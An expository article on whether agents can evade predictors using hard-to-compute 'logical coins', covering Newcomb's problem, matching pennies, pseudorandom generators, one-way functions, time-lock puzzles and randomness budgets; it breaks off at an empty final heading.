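# Logical coins: can an agent escape prediction with randomness that is only hard to compute?

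## Agents, predictors and three kinds of coin

A logical coin is a source of apparent chance whose outcome is a fixed mathematical fact, such as whether some remote digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is not random, but someone who has not computed it has no more reason to bet on odd than on even, so an agent (a person, a program, or anything else that chooses between actions) can use it to decide what to do. The idea comes up in decision theory and game theory because agents often face predictors. A predictor is anyone who forms a view of what the agent will do before it acts, and whose own act depends on that view. Examples include a goalkeeper who picks a side before the penalty kick and a company that studies a rival's bidding program before placing its own bid.

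Being predictable helps an agent in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor foresees that the agent will take only the opaque box, but in matching pennies a predictable agent loses to an opponent who can predict its choices.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. The open box holds $1,000 in plain sight, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this. (Nozick also had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expected to choose at random.)

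| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet given the predictor's record, nearly everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000. People have disagreed for more than fifty years about which of these facts should determine the choice, and each side has a theory to support it.

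Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so if p is the agent's probability that the box contains $1,000,000, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Two-boxing therefore ranks higher whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Against that predictor, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing.

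The predictor need not be nearly that accurate. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, which is barely better than guessing.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses an old pair of sentences to distinguish evidential from causal decision theory. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did," is nearly certain, since Kennedy was shot. The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," is a much bolder claim about how events would have run from a different starting point. Evidential decision theory weighs acts with probabilities of the first kind, while causal decision theory uses the second. The two theories usually agree, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, such as a predictor's earlier guess.

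Causal decision theorists answer the charge that their followers end up poor by saying that the set-up rewards irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they may also accept that a rational person with time to prepare should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the moment comes. So the two camps disagree about whether to one-box, but both would like the predictor to expect it.

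### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a penny at the same moment, heads up or tails up. If the pennies match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other. If they differ, the other player (the mismatcher) wins 1. Each cell below gives the matcher's payoff and then the mismatcher's.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
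| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both players show heads, the mismatcher does better by switching to tails. The matcher then does better by switching to tails too. That gives the mismatcher a reason to return to heads, the matcher follows, and the cycle through all four combinations starts again. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, so this game has none in fixed choices.

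The way out is a mixed strategy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher shows heads with probability q. The pennies match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the matcher's average winnings per round are (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If the mismatcher slightly favours tails, with q = 0.4, the matcher does best by always showing tails, which wins 0.2 per round on average. Any bias can be exploited in this way. At q = ½ the second factor is zero, so the matcher's average winnings are zero whatever the value of p. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped, and *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), uses it to show that the only steady state is for both players to mix half-and-half. This strategy is purely defensive, because a player who uses it breaks even on average against any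 opponent, clever or stupid.

A player can announce that they will show heads with probability one half and be no worse off, because every reply to that strategy does equally well on average. Only the outcome of the toss has to stay hidden until the opponent has chosen. If the opponent foresees the actual choice in a fraction a of the rounds, the player loses an average of 2a − 1 with 1 staked per round. The 99% predictor that rewards one-boxers in Newcomb's problem would therefore win an average of 0.98 per round at matching pennies.

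Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, chose to study matching pennies because it shows in the simplest form why players need randomness. They also point out that choosing heads or tails with equal probability, independently in each of n rounds, takes n random bits. Standard game theory assumes that the player has them.

### Why a program is easy to read

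A program often has no such supply. An ordinary program is deterministic. Given the same code, starting memory and inputs, it always produces the same output. A programmer can write "show heads with probability one half" into the specification, but a deterministic machine cannot carry that out without a random bit from outside. Most random number generators in programming languages are also deterministic. They start from a number, such as the clock reading, and compute a sequence that looks irregular.

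Many computers collect noise from their hardware, which an agent can use as a source of randomness. But an agent may run on a machine without that equipment, or on one whose inputs somebody else controls. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) begin by observing that players may not have access to true random bits, and add that people are bad at producing random-looking sequences unaided. A person without a coin is thus not much better off than a program without hardware noise.

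Determinism makes possible the most direct kind of predictor, the simulator, which runs the agent's program or a copy of the agent and reads off the answer. It needs the code, the inputs and the contents of the agent's memory, and it must finish before its own move is due. It doesn't need a theory of the agent's psychology or a track record. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its simulation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. If the agent is deterministic and the predictor's model of it is perfect, the model always gives the agent's own action. If the model is imperfect or the agent has some real chance in it, the prediction and the action are still correlated, but less strongly.

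A third decision theory, functional decision theory, builds on this observation. Under it, the agent chooses as though fixing the output of the function that both it and the predictor's model compute, and so it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In matching pennies, the observation is bad news for the player, because the simulator reproduces all of the program's reasoning about which side to show, however subtle.

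### Physical, seeded and logical coins

The agent needs to base its choice on something the predictor cannot foresee. There are three candidates, and each relies on the predictor lacking something different.

A physical coin is a source of chance whose outcome is not determined by any information available to the predictor in advance. The online essay *Cheating Omega* gives an example for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is commonly called Omega. The player carries a phone app that returns the result of a quantum event. After Omega has made the offer, the player uses the app to flip two coins, takes both boxes if both land tails, and otherwise takes one. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no prior fact determines how the flips will land. Even if Omega knows everything about the player and the phone, it can work out only the odds, which are three to one that the player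 will take one box.

The coin does not have to be quantum. An ordinary penny's path follows from the speed and spin of the throw, so a predictor that could measure the throw and calculate the path in time would foresee the result. Against any other predictor, the penny works as well as the app. Whether something counts as a physical coin therefore depends on who is trying to predict it. The same is true of the other two kinds of coin, where it causes more trouble.

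A seeded coin comes from a known program that starts from a short secret random string, the seed. Suppose an agent tosses a penny 128 times in private and memorises the results. For each round of matching pennies, it joins this string to the round number and applies a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length and gives an unrecognisably different output if the input changes slightly. The agent shows heads if the last bit of the output is 0 and tails if it is 1, so 128 tosses are enough for thousands of rounds. Cryptographers call a sequence of this kind pseudorandom when a computation determines it but no observer within a stated limit of computing power can tell it from true randomness.

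The predictor may know everything about the program except the seed, including the hash function and the rule for reading the last bit. If it can copy the agent's memory, it has the seed too, and the coin is worthless. Otherwise, it can try every possible seed and keep those that fit the moves the agent has already made. A 20-bit seed has about a million candidates, which a laptop can check almost at once. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, too many for any computer on Earth to finish checking. Budinich and Fortnow's definition of a generator requires its input to be truly random, so a seeded coin still needs some physical randomness, although a small amount is enough for many flips.

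To predict a logical coin, a predictor needs only to do a calculation, using information it could find in a textbook. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* takes a thought experiment that depends on a coin toss and replaces the toss with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi. Someone who has not calculated the digit is in a state of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what they know. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, uses the googolth digit of pi as its example (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). One half seems the natural probability that this digit is odd, but the entry points out that probability theory normally assumes a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it knows. For such a reasoner, the probability is either 0 or 1.

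Neither digit works well as a coin. An ordinary computer finds the 10,000th digit in a fraction of a second, so that digit is unpredictable only to a predictor that hasn't computed it. No known method can compute the googolth digit, so the predictor can't predict it, but the agent can't read it and so can't act on it. A working logical coin must be easy enough for the agent to compute but hard enough that the predictor does not compute it.

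A long chain of hashes is easier to tune, because the agent can make it longer or shorter. The agent hashes a public phrase, hashes the result, and repeats this for, say, a billion steps. Each step needs the output of the one before, so there is no known way to skip to the end. A coin read off a hash function, or hash coin, is seeded if the starting phrase is a random secret and logical if the phrase is public, even though the program is the same.

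Suppose an agent using the public version of the coin faces a simulator. The agent is a program that computes its billion hashes and shows heads or tails according to the result. By running the agent, the simulator computes the same hashes, even if it has not identified the coin in the code. A quantum event or an inaccessible seed would prevent the simulator from reproducing the result, but the public coin uses neither. Since the predictor can in principle compute the coin as well as the agent can, any remaining escape must depend on how long the computation takes. The predictor has to fill the box before the agent chooses, or lay down its penny at the same moment, and a billion hashes take time on any machine.

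## What makes a coin unpredictable: secrets, computing power and deadlines

In the 1980s cryptographers worked out what properties a computed sequence needs to replace coin tosses. Their theory covers seeded coins, because it assumes an opponent who knows the program but not the seed. A logical coin has no secret seed, so it is unpredictable only if the predictor can't compute the result before its deadline.

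### Unpredictable and pseudorandom sequences

A generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string of n bits, for instance 128 private penny tosses into 1,000 moves at matching pennies. There are two natural ways to test whether the output is as good as n real tosses.

One test is to show an observer the bits one at a time and ask for the next. The generator is next-bit unpredictable if no efficient observer does noticeably better than guessing at any position. "Efficient" means that the observer's computation grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An observer does not do "noticeably" better if, for every constant c, its chance of a correct guess is at most ½ + 1/n<sup>c</sup> once n is large enough. Next-bit unpredictability is the property a matching-pennies player cares about. Hubáček and colleagues trace this way of defining generators to Manuel Blum and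 Silvio Micali in 1984.

In the other test, the observer sees a complete string and must say whether it came from the generator or from real tosses. The observer may look for any pattern, such as a shortage of long runs or a second half that resembles the first. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient observer answers "generator" almost equally often on both, meaning that for every c, the two probabilities differ by less than 1/n<sup>c</sup> once n is large enough. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic program whose output, on a truly random seed, is computationally indistinguishable from n fair tosses.

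In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes the next-bit test exactly when it passes the whole-string test, although the whole-string test looks much harder to pass. Half of the proof is easy, because an observer who can guess the next bit can use those guesses to spot the generator. The other half starts with an observer who answers "generator" 10 percentage points more often on generated strings of 1,000 bits than on real tosses. The proof uses hybrid strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are real tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the hybrids change from pure tosses to pure generator output, so at some point a single extra generated bit must raise the rate of "generator" answers by at least 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. To predict that bit, a predictor puts a random guess in its place, fills the rest of the string with real tosses, and shows it to the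 observer. The predictor keeps the guess if the observer answers "generator" and reverses it otherwise, which gives the right bit with probability at least 0.5001.

An edge of 0.0001 would be worth very little in practice, but it counts in the formal theory because a noticeable margin divided by n is still noticeable. For the agent, the theorem means that an opponent within the computing limit can't beat guessing with any statistical test or search for patterns, whatever its theory about the agent's play.

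### One-way functions

Whether such generators exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert on random inputs. Multiplying primes is the usual example. A computer multiplies two 1,000-digit primes in an instant, but no published method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time. Formally, someone picks a random n-bit input x and shows the opponent f(x). The function f is one-way if every efficient opponent has a probability below 1/n<sup>c</sup> of finding x or any other input with the same output, again for every c and large enough n.

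Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. As Budinich and Fortnow state the result, if one-way functions exist, a seed of n<sup>δ</sup> bits is enough for n moves, for any δ above zero. A million moves would need a thousand random bits with δ = ½ and a hundred with δ = ⅓, but the theorem guarantees this only for sufficiently large n.

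A generator yields a one-way function because anyone who could work back from its output to the seed could also tell that output from real coin tosses. Suppose the generator stretches 128 bits to 256. Given a 256-bit string, that person could look for a seed, run the generator on it, and check whether the string comes out. The generator's output would pass this test, but real tosses almost never would, because 2<sup>128</sup> seeds can produce at most one in 2<sup>128</sup> of the possible 256-bit strings.

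Building a generator from a one-way function is harder. A function f can output half its input unchanged and still be hard to invert, so the generator needs a bit that stays hidden. The standard method draws a second random string r, as long as the random input x, and takes the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. Anyone who could predict this bit from f(x) and r could also invert f, a standard result that *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) uses. If f is one-to-one on strings of n bits, then f(x), r and the parity bit together look random and are one bit longer than x and r. Applying f again to f(x) gives another bit, and this step can be repeated. Håstad and his co-authors had to deal with functions that are not one-to-one, which takes far more work.

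Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Anyone can check a proposed input by computing f on it, so if quick checking always meant quick solving, there would be no one-way functions. P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

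Even a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that a logical coin exists. It would show that some checkable problem has hard instances, but a coin needs a one-way function, which must be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) recounts how Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass tied the existence of one-way functions to the average difficulty of one problem, which is to compute, for a random string, the length of the shortest program that prints it within a set time. One-way functions exist if and only if every efficient method gets this wrong on more than a small share of strings.

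Most computer scientists expect that one-way functions exist, but recent results are a reason not to rely too heavily on such expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. (3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of conditions on three variables each.) Later, on 23 November 2026, each company released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which strengthened the case for hardness. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes going from 97% to 95% confidence in P ≠ NP after the refutation and back up to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

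A seeded coin depends on an unproved conjecture of the same general kind as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though not on that hypothesis itself. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that no AI system has publicly broken widely used encryption. They quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back cryptographic results.

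If one-way functions turned out not to exist, little of cryptography would survive. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) lists among the exceptions secret sharing and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses up one random bit for every bit of the message. Like someone using a one-time pad, an agent playing matching pennies would then need fresh randomness in proportion to the number of rounds.

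In practice the agent would use a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which returns 256 bits. The theorems above concern what happens as n grows, so they don't show that any particular function or seed length is secure. The agent relies instead on years of attacks by many people, which have produced no published method much better than trying every seed. One output bit gives a fair coin. For other odds, the agent can read the first 32 bits as a whole number and act if it is below the chosen fraction of 2<sup>32</sup>. For a 99% chance, for example, it acts if the number is below 0.99 × 2<sup>32</sup>.

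### A coin without a seed

All the probabilities in these definitions come from the random seed. Without one, they collapse. The last bit of the hash of a public phrase is either 0 or 1, so one of two very short programs, "print 0" and "print 1," predicts it perfectly and at once. By the cryptographers' definition no logical coin is unpredictable, however long its computation. The predictor's only difficulty is that it can't tell which of the two programs is right until it has done the work. (What probability it should give the bit in the meantime is a question about logical uncertainty.)

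A complexity generator falls between the seeded coin and the logical coin. Budinich and Fortnow distinguish it from a cryptographic generator, which has to withstand every efficient observer, including those that compute for much longer than the generator does. A complexity generator has to withstand only observers of one fixed size, and it may take longer to run than they do. It also needs only a tiny seed, of C × log n bits for n moves, where C is a constant. With C = 2, a million moves take a seed of about 40 bits, which leaves roughly a trillion possibilities, and an opponent with enough time could try them all. Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed that these generators exist exactly when some problem solvable in exponential time also needs circuits of exponential size, which is another unproved assumption.

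An agent with a 40-bit seed is therefore safe only if the opponent can't search the possible seeds before the deadline. Without a seed, the agent has a logical coin, and its safety depends entirely on how much the opponent can compute in that time.

### Computations that more machines cannot shorten

A computation that takes a lot of work can still finish quickly if many computers share it. Suppose the agent's coin is the answer to a search through 10<sup>12</sup> keys, at 10<sup>7</sup> keys a second. One computer needs up to 28 hours, but a thousand computers can divide the keys among themselves and finish within 100 seconds. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, rejected key search for this reason as a way to lock up a message for a set time. They also objected that the searcher may find the key early or late, so the sender controls only the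 average time.

Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation that has to be done step by step. They compared it to pregnancy, since two women can't have a baby in four and a half months. A chain of hashes works this way because each step uses the output of the one before, so a second machine can't start on a step until the previous one is finished. If the hash function behaves like a huge table of random entries, nobody can guess a later value in the chain without looking up every entry on the way.

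Their own puzzle uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get a number N. The solver starts with a smaller number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by N, and repeats this for a set number of steps. Take N = 77 = 7 × 11 and start from 2. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the tenth value is 16. Someone who knows the factors can find the answer faster. They compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and get 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, this shortcut replaces trillions of squarings with a calculation that takes a moment.

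Repeated squaring can be a risky coin because anyone who knows the prime factors of N can read the result immediately. An agent that chose the primes and remembers them can read its coin while everyone else has to wait, but any copy of the agent will have the primes too. A predictor that chose N can also read the coin immediately. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for a chain of hashes.

A verifiable delay function is a step-by-step computation whose output is quick to check. *Slow and Steady* (2026) uses a definition in which an honest user needs τ steps to compute the output, and an opponent with many parallel processors can't tell that output from a random string in significantly fewer steps. A third party can use a short proof to confirm the output in a time that hardly grows with τ. An agent that has promised to follow its coin could use the proof to show that it kept the promise.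 A plain chain of 10<sup>12</sup> hashes has no short proof, but after acting the agent can publish every billionth value, and a thousand checkers can each recompute one stretch in 100 seconds.

Nobody has proved that any of these functions needs all its steps. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to speed up repeated squaring much through parallel work, beyond a little within each squaring. They also noted that a fast computer would finish sooner than a slow one, so the time the steps take depends on the opponent's machine. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) gives a lower bound of T/ρ seconds for a delay of T steps, where ρ is the most steps the opponent can take per second. The value of ρ is an assumption about hardware that cryptography can't establish.

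### A day's work against an hour's

Suppose an agent gets its coin flip from the last hash in a chain of 10<sup>12</sup> and can compute 10<sup>7</sup> hashes a second. The chain takes 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours. A predictor has a full copy of the agent and learns the starting phrase one hour before it must commit to a prediction. To finish in time, it must compute about 2.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> hashes a second, so it needs a chip 28 times as fast as the agent's. Using many ordinary chips in parallel wouldn't help, because each hash is computed from the one before it.

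The agent has to spend the 28 hours too before it can act. In general, if the predictor's hardware is A times as fast as the agent's and its deadline is D hours after it learns the phrase, the chain must take the agent more than A × D hours. This works in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box and leaves, and the agent may be able to take its time. Matching pennies is different if both players learn the phrase together and have to move at the same time, because if the agent can finish the chain by then, so can any opponent that runs the same program on a machine at least as fast.

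*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) treats 10 as a reasonable estimate of A, based on records set by people who run ordinary processors far above their rated speed. At that ratio, the predictor in the example needs 2.8 hours and misses its deadline by a wide margin. Experience with a famous puzzle suggests that the agent should assume a larger A.

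In 1999 the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved a repeated-squaring puzzle that Ron Rivest had designed to last another 35 years. Rivest, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, explained twenty years later how the estimate came about. A computer of the time managed about 3,000 squarings a second in the programming language Java. Rivest assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which makes a factor of 13 and then a factor of 5. Adding up the years gave about 80 trillion squarings. (At a constant 3,000 a second the job would have taken some 845 years, so nearly all of the plan depended on the forecast of faster machines.)

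Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, finished the puzzle on 15 April 2019, 15 years earlier than expected according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. His software ran for three years and three months, which works out to roughly 780,000 squarings a second. That is 260 times the 1999 speed, while Rivest had forecast only a 65-fold increase by 2034. A second team took two months with a programmable chip, or about 15 million squarings a second.

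Neither solver found a way around the squarings. My TechDecisions quoted Rivest as saying that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen "by much more than I predicted." Part of the error probably came from the Java measurement, which set a slow baseline. Decades of hardware progress matter little to an agent whose coin has to hold for an hour. The gap between the two solvers is more relevant, because they worked on the same puzzle at the same date. One was nearly 20 times faster than the other, about twice the estimate of 10. Squaring large numbers is a different task from hashing, but a predictor with a similar advantage would finish the example's chain in about 1.4 hours, and an agent that had settled for a 14-hour chain would have lost.

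### Which coin works against which predictor

The table compares four coins against four predictors. A predictor given only the policy knows the odds of each action but nothing about how the agent tosses its coin. A predictor with the code but not the memory can read the whole program, including any public phrase, but can't see a stored seed. A predictor with a full copy of the agent can read the memory too.

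| Coin | Knows only the policy | Knows the code, not the memory | Full copy, less time than the agent | Full copy, as much time as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of public text | Safe | Predictable | Predictable | Predictable |
| Long chain on public text | Safe | Safe only if the predictor cannot finish the chain | Safe only if the predictor cannot finish the chain | Predictable, given hardware as fast as the agent's |
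| Hash of a secret seed | Safe | Safe if the seed is long and the hash function sound | Predictable | Predictable |
| Physical coin | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

For the two coins that use public text, a predictor that has the agent's code gains nothing from also having a copy of its memory, because neither coin depends on anything in the memory. Only the seeded coin is easier to predict with a full copy. A full copy doesn't help predict a physical coin, because the copy has to make its own toss.

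An agent can combine the two kinds of protection by running the long chain from a secret seed. A predictor with only the code then can't start the chain because it lacks the seed, and one with a full copy still has to compute 10<sup>12</sup> hashes. The agent needs the same 28 hours as before.

### Copied seeds, early starts and reworded offers

A seed stops being secret if the predictor copies the agent after the agent has drawn it. A copy made at noon doesn't contain a seed drawn at one o'clock, so drawing the seed late is safer. If the agent can still toss a physical coin when it has to decide, it could use that toss for the decision and wouldn't need a seed. A seeded coin is useful to an agent that had access to randomness only earlier, or that has too little randomness for the number of decisions ahead.

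The predictor may not need a complete copy of the seed, because each bit that leaks halves the number of seeds left to test. If the seed is a clock reading in milliseconds, it has only 86.4 million possible values per day. A predictor that knows the day the program started and has seen a few dozen of the program's moves can test all the possible values in about nine seconds at 10<sup>7</sup> hashes a second.

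A long chain fails if the predictor gets more time than the agent allowed for. In matching pennies, if the agent has already committed its penny, an opponent who can stall can finish computing the chain before choosing its own. The predictor can also start early. The delay in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations* runs from the moment the input becomes available, so if the phrase has been in the agent's published code for a week, the predictor has had a week to compute the chain. It can also use one run of the chain to predict every agent that uses the same phrase. A remote digit of pi is an extreme case of this weakness, because anyone may have computed it at any time in the past and written it down.

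To guard against early starts, the agent can hash something new, but the newest thing it has may be the text of the offer, which the predictor writes. Suppose the agent decides by the last bit of the offer's hash. The predictor can hash a draft and, if the bit is wrong, change "I am offering you" to "I offer you" and try again. It needs two drafts on average. If the predictor needs k bits to come out in a particular way, each draft succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so it needs about 2<sup>k</sup> drafts. For k = 20 that is about a million. A letter with twenty places where either of two words would do has 1,048,576 versions, and a computer can hash them all in a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above.

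Making the chain longer is of limited help here. Each draft now takes 28 hours, but the drafts are independent, so the predictor can give each one its own machine, just as Rivest and colleagues' key searcher splits up the keys. With about a thousand machines, it can expect to fix ten bits of the outcome in a little over a day. Since the predictor decides when to make the offer, it has no deadline until it sets one. If the agent hashes the time of arrival, the predictor could even keep the wording the same and choose the minute at which to send the letter. It could also make offers only to agents whose coins fall the way it wants.

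To stop this, the agent has to mix in something that the predictor neither chose nor could foresee when it fixed the text. A secret seed works if the predictor has no copy of it. Numbers from a public lottery drawn after the predictor has committed itself also work, but the agent is then relying on physical randomness that someone else generates.

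## Repeated matching pennies with too little randomness

An agent needs a thousand random bits to play a thousand rounds of matching pennies safely. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if it has only n(1 − g) random bits for n rounds, where g is between 0 and 1 and each round has a stake of 1, an opponent that knows its program and has unlimited computing power can win at least g per round on average. If the agent has 600 bits for 1,000 rounds, for example, g is 0.4 and it should expect to lose at least 400 to such an opponent.

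### Betting with the majority

Before the game, the opponent lists every possible outcome of the agent's b random bits. The agent's program is deterministic once those bits are fixed, so the list gives 2<sup>b</sup> possible strategies, one of which the agent is following. In each round, the opponent computes the next move of every strategy still on the list and bets on the most common one. After the agent moves, the opponent crosses off the strategies that would have moved differently. The opponent needs no random bits of its own.

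Suppose the agent has one secret bit and plays four rounds against the matcher. It plays HTTH if the bit is 0 and HHTH if the bit is 1.

| Round | Agent's move if the bit is 0 | Agent's move if the bit is 1 | Opponent shows | Opponent's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | 1 |
| 2 | T | H | either side | 0 |
| 3 | T | T | T | 1 |
| 4 | H | H | H | 1 |

The opponent earns 3 in four rounds, or ¾ per round, which matches the formula for one bit and four rounds. If the agent had no secret bit and always played HTTH, the list would have a single entry and the opponent would win every round. An agent with a logical coin also has no secret bits. Even if its moves come from a remote stretch of pi, an opponent with unlimited computing power can work out the only sequence it could play and win every round.

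The general proof keeps track of the opponent's winnings and the length of the list. Let p be the share of the remaining strategies that are in the majority, so p is at least ½. The opponent wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, so it wins 2p − 1 on average. If it wins, a fraction p of the list survives, and if it loses, a fraction 1 − p. The base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which is the number of bits the opponent still doesn't know, therefore falls on average by

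H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p),

which is the entropy of a coin with bias p.

| p | Average winnings, 2p − 1 | Average bits learned, H(p) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is never below 1. It equals 1 at both ends, and in between the curve H(p) lies above the line 2 − 2p that joins its endpoints. So in every round the agent loses money, secrecy or some of each.

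Let the opponent's score be its winnings minus the logarithm of the list's length. The list starts with 2<sup>n(1 − g)</sup> entries, so the score starts at −n(1 − g). It rises by at least 1 per round on average, so after n rounds its average is at least −n(1 − g) + n = gn. The agent's true strategy always stays on the list, so the logarithm is never negative and the winnings are never less than the score. The opponent therefore wins at least gn in total on average, or g per round.

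### How to spend a short supply

An agent can also hold its losses to g per round by tossing a fair coin in each round until its bits run out, then playing a fixed pattern. With 600 bits, it breaks even on average over the first 600 rounds and loses at most the other 400.

An agent loses more by spreading its randomness evenly over the rounds than by concentrating it in some of them. Suppose the agent has an average of half a bit of entropy per round. It could use all of it by tossing a coin in every round that lands heads 89% of the time, but an opponent who always bet on heads would win an average of 0.78 per round. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin in every second round and loses all the others, it loses an average of only 0.5 per round.

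Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada analysed this kind of budgeting in 2000 for all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. As Hubáček and colleagues explain, Neyman and Okada start from the best payoff a player can guarantee in one round with a given amount of entropy, then let the player use more entropy in some rounds than in others. For matching pennies, their formula gives a loss of exactly g per round.

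If both players are short of random bits, the game has no exact equilibrium. Each could expect to profit from the other's shortage, but in a zero-sum game they can't both win on average. An approximate equilibrium may still exist, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε per round by changing strategy alone. Budinich and Fortnow prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when both players have at least n(1 − ε) random bits.

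They also consider an endless game in which each round counts slightly less than the one before. A finite supply of randomness is enough to keep an opponent's total gain small, because the late rounds count for little. If each round counts 99% as much as the previous one, then by their formula 917 random bits keep the total possible gain below 0.01.

### Opponents with limited time

The majority bet is practical only if the list is short. Against a 20-bit seed, the opponent has usually found the right strategy after about 20 rounds, and over 1,000 rounds it wins at least 980 on average. Against a 128-bit seed, it would in theory still win at least 872 on average, but no computer could go through the list. A particular program may allow a shortcut, but Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the majority is in general as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

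They therefore turn to players whose running time is at most some fixed power of n. If one-way functions exist, a seed of n<sup>δ</sup> bits, for any δ > 0, is enough for an approximate equilibrium between such players when n is large. Neither player can then gain as much as 1/n<sup>k</sup> by deviating, for any chosen k. If one-way functions don't exist, there are no such equilibria.

The proof of the positive half is by contradiction. If an efficient opponent could win noticeably more than half the time against an agent whose moves come from a pseudorandom generator, there would be some round that it wins more than half the time. Anyone could then test an unknown string by playing the opponent against it and checking who wins that round. The opponent would win half the time against real coin tosses and more often against the generator, so the test would tell the two apart, which no efficient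 test can do for a pseudorandom generator.

If there are no one-way functions, there are no pseudorandom generators either, and an efficient predictor can guess some of the agent's moves with better than even odds. Hubáček and colleagues show that even n − 1 random bits are then too few for n rounds. But the opponent's advantage may be very small. The opponent in their proof plays at random until the predictor offers a guess, bets on that guess, and then returns to random play, so it profits from only one round in n. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a constant amount per round, as an opponent with unlimited computing power can.

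The agent must keep its seed secret. In Budinich and Fortnow's model, each player can run any program the other might use, so the seed is all the opponent lacks to simulate the agent. If the opponent learns the seed, it can run the generator once, with as little computation as the agent used, and win every round. One-way functions let the agent turn a few secret bits into many hard-to-predict moves, but the agent must have some secret bits to start with.

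### Trading randomness for running time

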